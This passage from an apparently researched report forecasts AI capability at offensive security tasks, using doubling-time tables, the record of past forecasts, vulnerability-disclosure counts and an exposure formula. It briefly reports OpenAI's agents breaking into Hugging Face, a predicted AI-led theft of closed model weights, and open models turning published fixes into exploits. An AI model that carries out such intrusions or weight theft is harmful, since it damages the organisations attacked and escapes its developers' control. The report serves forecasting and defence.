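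The last step is an estimate, because METR's and AISI's tasks are too short to measure such a horizon reliably. The estimate is consistent with the 12-hour minimum for Mythos Preview in April, though AISI used different tasks and a slightly larger token budget.

The slow case uses Lyptus's doubling time since 2019, and the middle case uses its doubling time since 2024. The fast case halves the middle case's doubling time, as would happen if METR's doubled pace applied fully to security.

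| Case | Doubling time | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9.8 months | 24 hours | 56 hours | 130 hours |
| Middle | 5.7 months | 24 hours | 103 hours | 440 hours |
| Fast | 2.85 months | 24 hours | 440 hours | 8,200 hours |

The last figure is about four years of full-time work. Nobody has timed people on security tasks that long, so it means little more than that the length is beyond what testers can measure. AISI warns that its own exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

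The next table changes one assumption of the middle case at a time.

| Changed assumption | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 hours | 440 hours |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 68 hours | 190 hours |
| Doubling time of 4.7 months | 140 hours | 830 hours |
| Mythos Preview's lead did not last | 45 hours | 190 hours |
| The lead was 13 months instead of seven | 220 hours | 940 hours |
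| Experts need half the assumed time | 52 hours | 220 hours |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 26 hours | 110 hours |
| Ten million tokens instead of two million | 350 hours | 1,500 hours |

Changing the starting value, success rate or token budget multiplies both years' figures by the same factor, but an error in the doubling time compounds. Using a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of 5.7 raises the 2027 figure by a little over a third and the 2028 figure by almost 90%. For 2027, the token budget matters more than the choice between those two doubling times.

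Existing tests could barely distinguish the three cases. In December 2027, a model would complete a 12-hour task 82% of the time in the slow case, 90% in the middle case and 97% in the fast one. Longer tasks would separate the cases better but take far more work to prepare, since timing three experts on one 100-hour task takes 300 hours.

### How earlier forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had underestimated progress. Most forecasters thought METR's 80% horizon for software tasks would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's own early forecasts were also too slow. Todd had often guessed halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one seen since 2024, but the faster trend continued.

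In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the largest error among the five benchmarks was also on a security benchmark, Cybench. The best score was 35% when 421 people made their forecasts. Their median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. In odds (successes per failure), they expected a threefold improvement, but the actual improvement was more than eightfold. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The group was almost exactly right on mathematics and too optimistic about software repairs, so general pessimism about AI does not explain its error on security.

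This record is a reason to give the slow case less weight than the fast one for 2027, but it covers a short period in which progress happened to accelerate, and forecasters who have just missed a rise can easily overcorrect. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, so test scores can rise quickly without equally large effects outside the test.

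### Current forecasts and disagreements

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) summarises the outlook of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC expects AI to make attacks more frequent and intense through 2027, and considers it almost certain that AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. In the near term, it expects only highly capable attackers to use the full potential of the best models, while many others adapt commercial and open models. The outlook gives no rate of increase, so almost any increase would be consistent with it.

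In May 2026, Koch forecast that AI would perform semi-autonomous reconnaissance and help combine exploits in 6 to 18 months, and that capable attackers would use it for vulnerability research and exploit development in 18 to 36 months. Six months later, Google reported real attacks in which an AI system had built exploits without human involvement. One report doesn't show that the practice is common, but at least part of the last stage of Koch's forecast arrived a year or more early.

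The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* include an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a closed model, which are the numbers someone needs to run it privately. The report has graded 69 of its own earlier forecasts, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Those forecasts covered all of AI, so the 48% success rate is weak evidence about whether this prediction will come true.

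Vlcek argues that the hardest flaws will stay scarce, which would limit what faster discovery achieves. Vlcek reasons that an exploit is valuable only while few people know the flaw behind it, so buyers pay for whatever the common tools miss. Vlcek's company, AISLE, gains if customers believe that public models are not enough, and the article ends by offering readers a code audit.

Top exploits can stay scarce even as task horizons lengthen, because the hardest targets can become harder as the tools improve. Exploit prices are one possible test of this. If the top price keeps doubling about every four years, it will be about $10 million to $13 million in December 2028. A sharp fall would suggest that AI had made even the best exploits common, unless demand had also fallen.

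Epoch AI cautions that higher spending may explain much of the rise in flaws found. If so, the projection's middle case describes exploitation better than discovery, and the number of flaws found will depend heavily on how much companies continue to spend.

### From more flaws to more attacks

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Yet Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

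The polls covered only a few months and asked individuals, who may not know about a breach at a company that holds their data. The polls therefore can't show that AI-assisted attacks are rare. But if attacks on ordinary people had grown as fast as disclosures, the polls should have detected the increase.

Attackers get no benefit from a flaw that only defenders know about and that they fix before anyone else finds it. A rough measure of the danger is therefore

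exposure = flaws known to attackers × days that users remain unprotected

Exposure would stay the same if attackers learned of ten times as many flaws but users received fixes in three days instead of 30, and it would double if the number of flaws held steady but fixes took twice as long.

Triage, which means sorting reports and deciding what to fix first, can lengthen that delay. Anthropic's Project Glasswing claimed more than 10,000 serious findings by July 2026, many still undisclosed. Even at June's record rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost seven months. Better models can reduce triage work as well as add to it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false reports and better judgement of severity, both of which save maintainers time.

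Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who can do this don't need to find flaws themselves, so releasing updates faster may prevent more harm than finding additional flaws.

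Many attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Koch cites a 2025 Verizon report that lists stolen credentials alongside exploited vulnerabilities as the leading ways into an organisation. Suppose flaws account for a fifth of successful break-ins. If those break-ins doubled and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%. AI could also increase the other break-ins, for instance by writing more convincing fraudulent messages, but that would require a separate forecast from one about vulnerability research.

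Limits on access to the best models give defenders some time. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones on security benchmarks, near the top of AISI's earlier range of four to seven months. If that lag holds in the middle case, open models will reach a 100-hour horizon in about June or July 2028. If a closed model is stolen, as the State of AI Report predicts, the delay would not apply to that model.

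Defenders can use the same tools. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, said the best models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, though his company's business depends on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. For example, a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.
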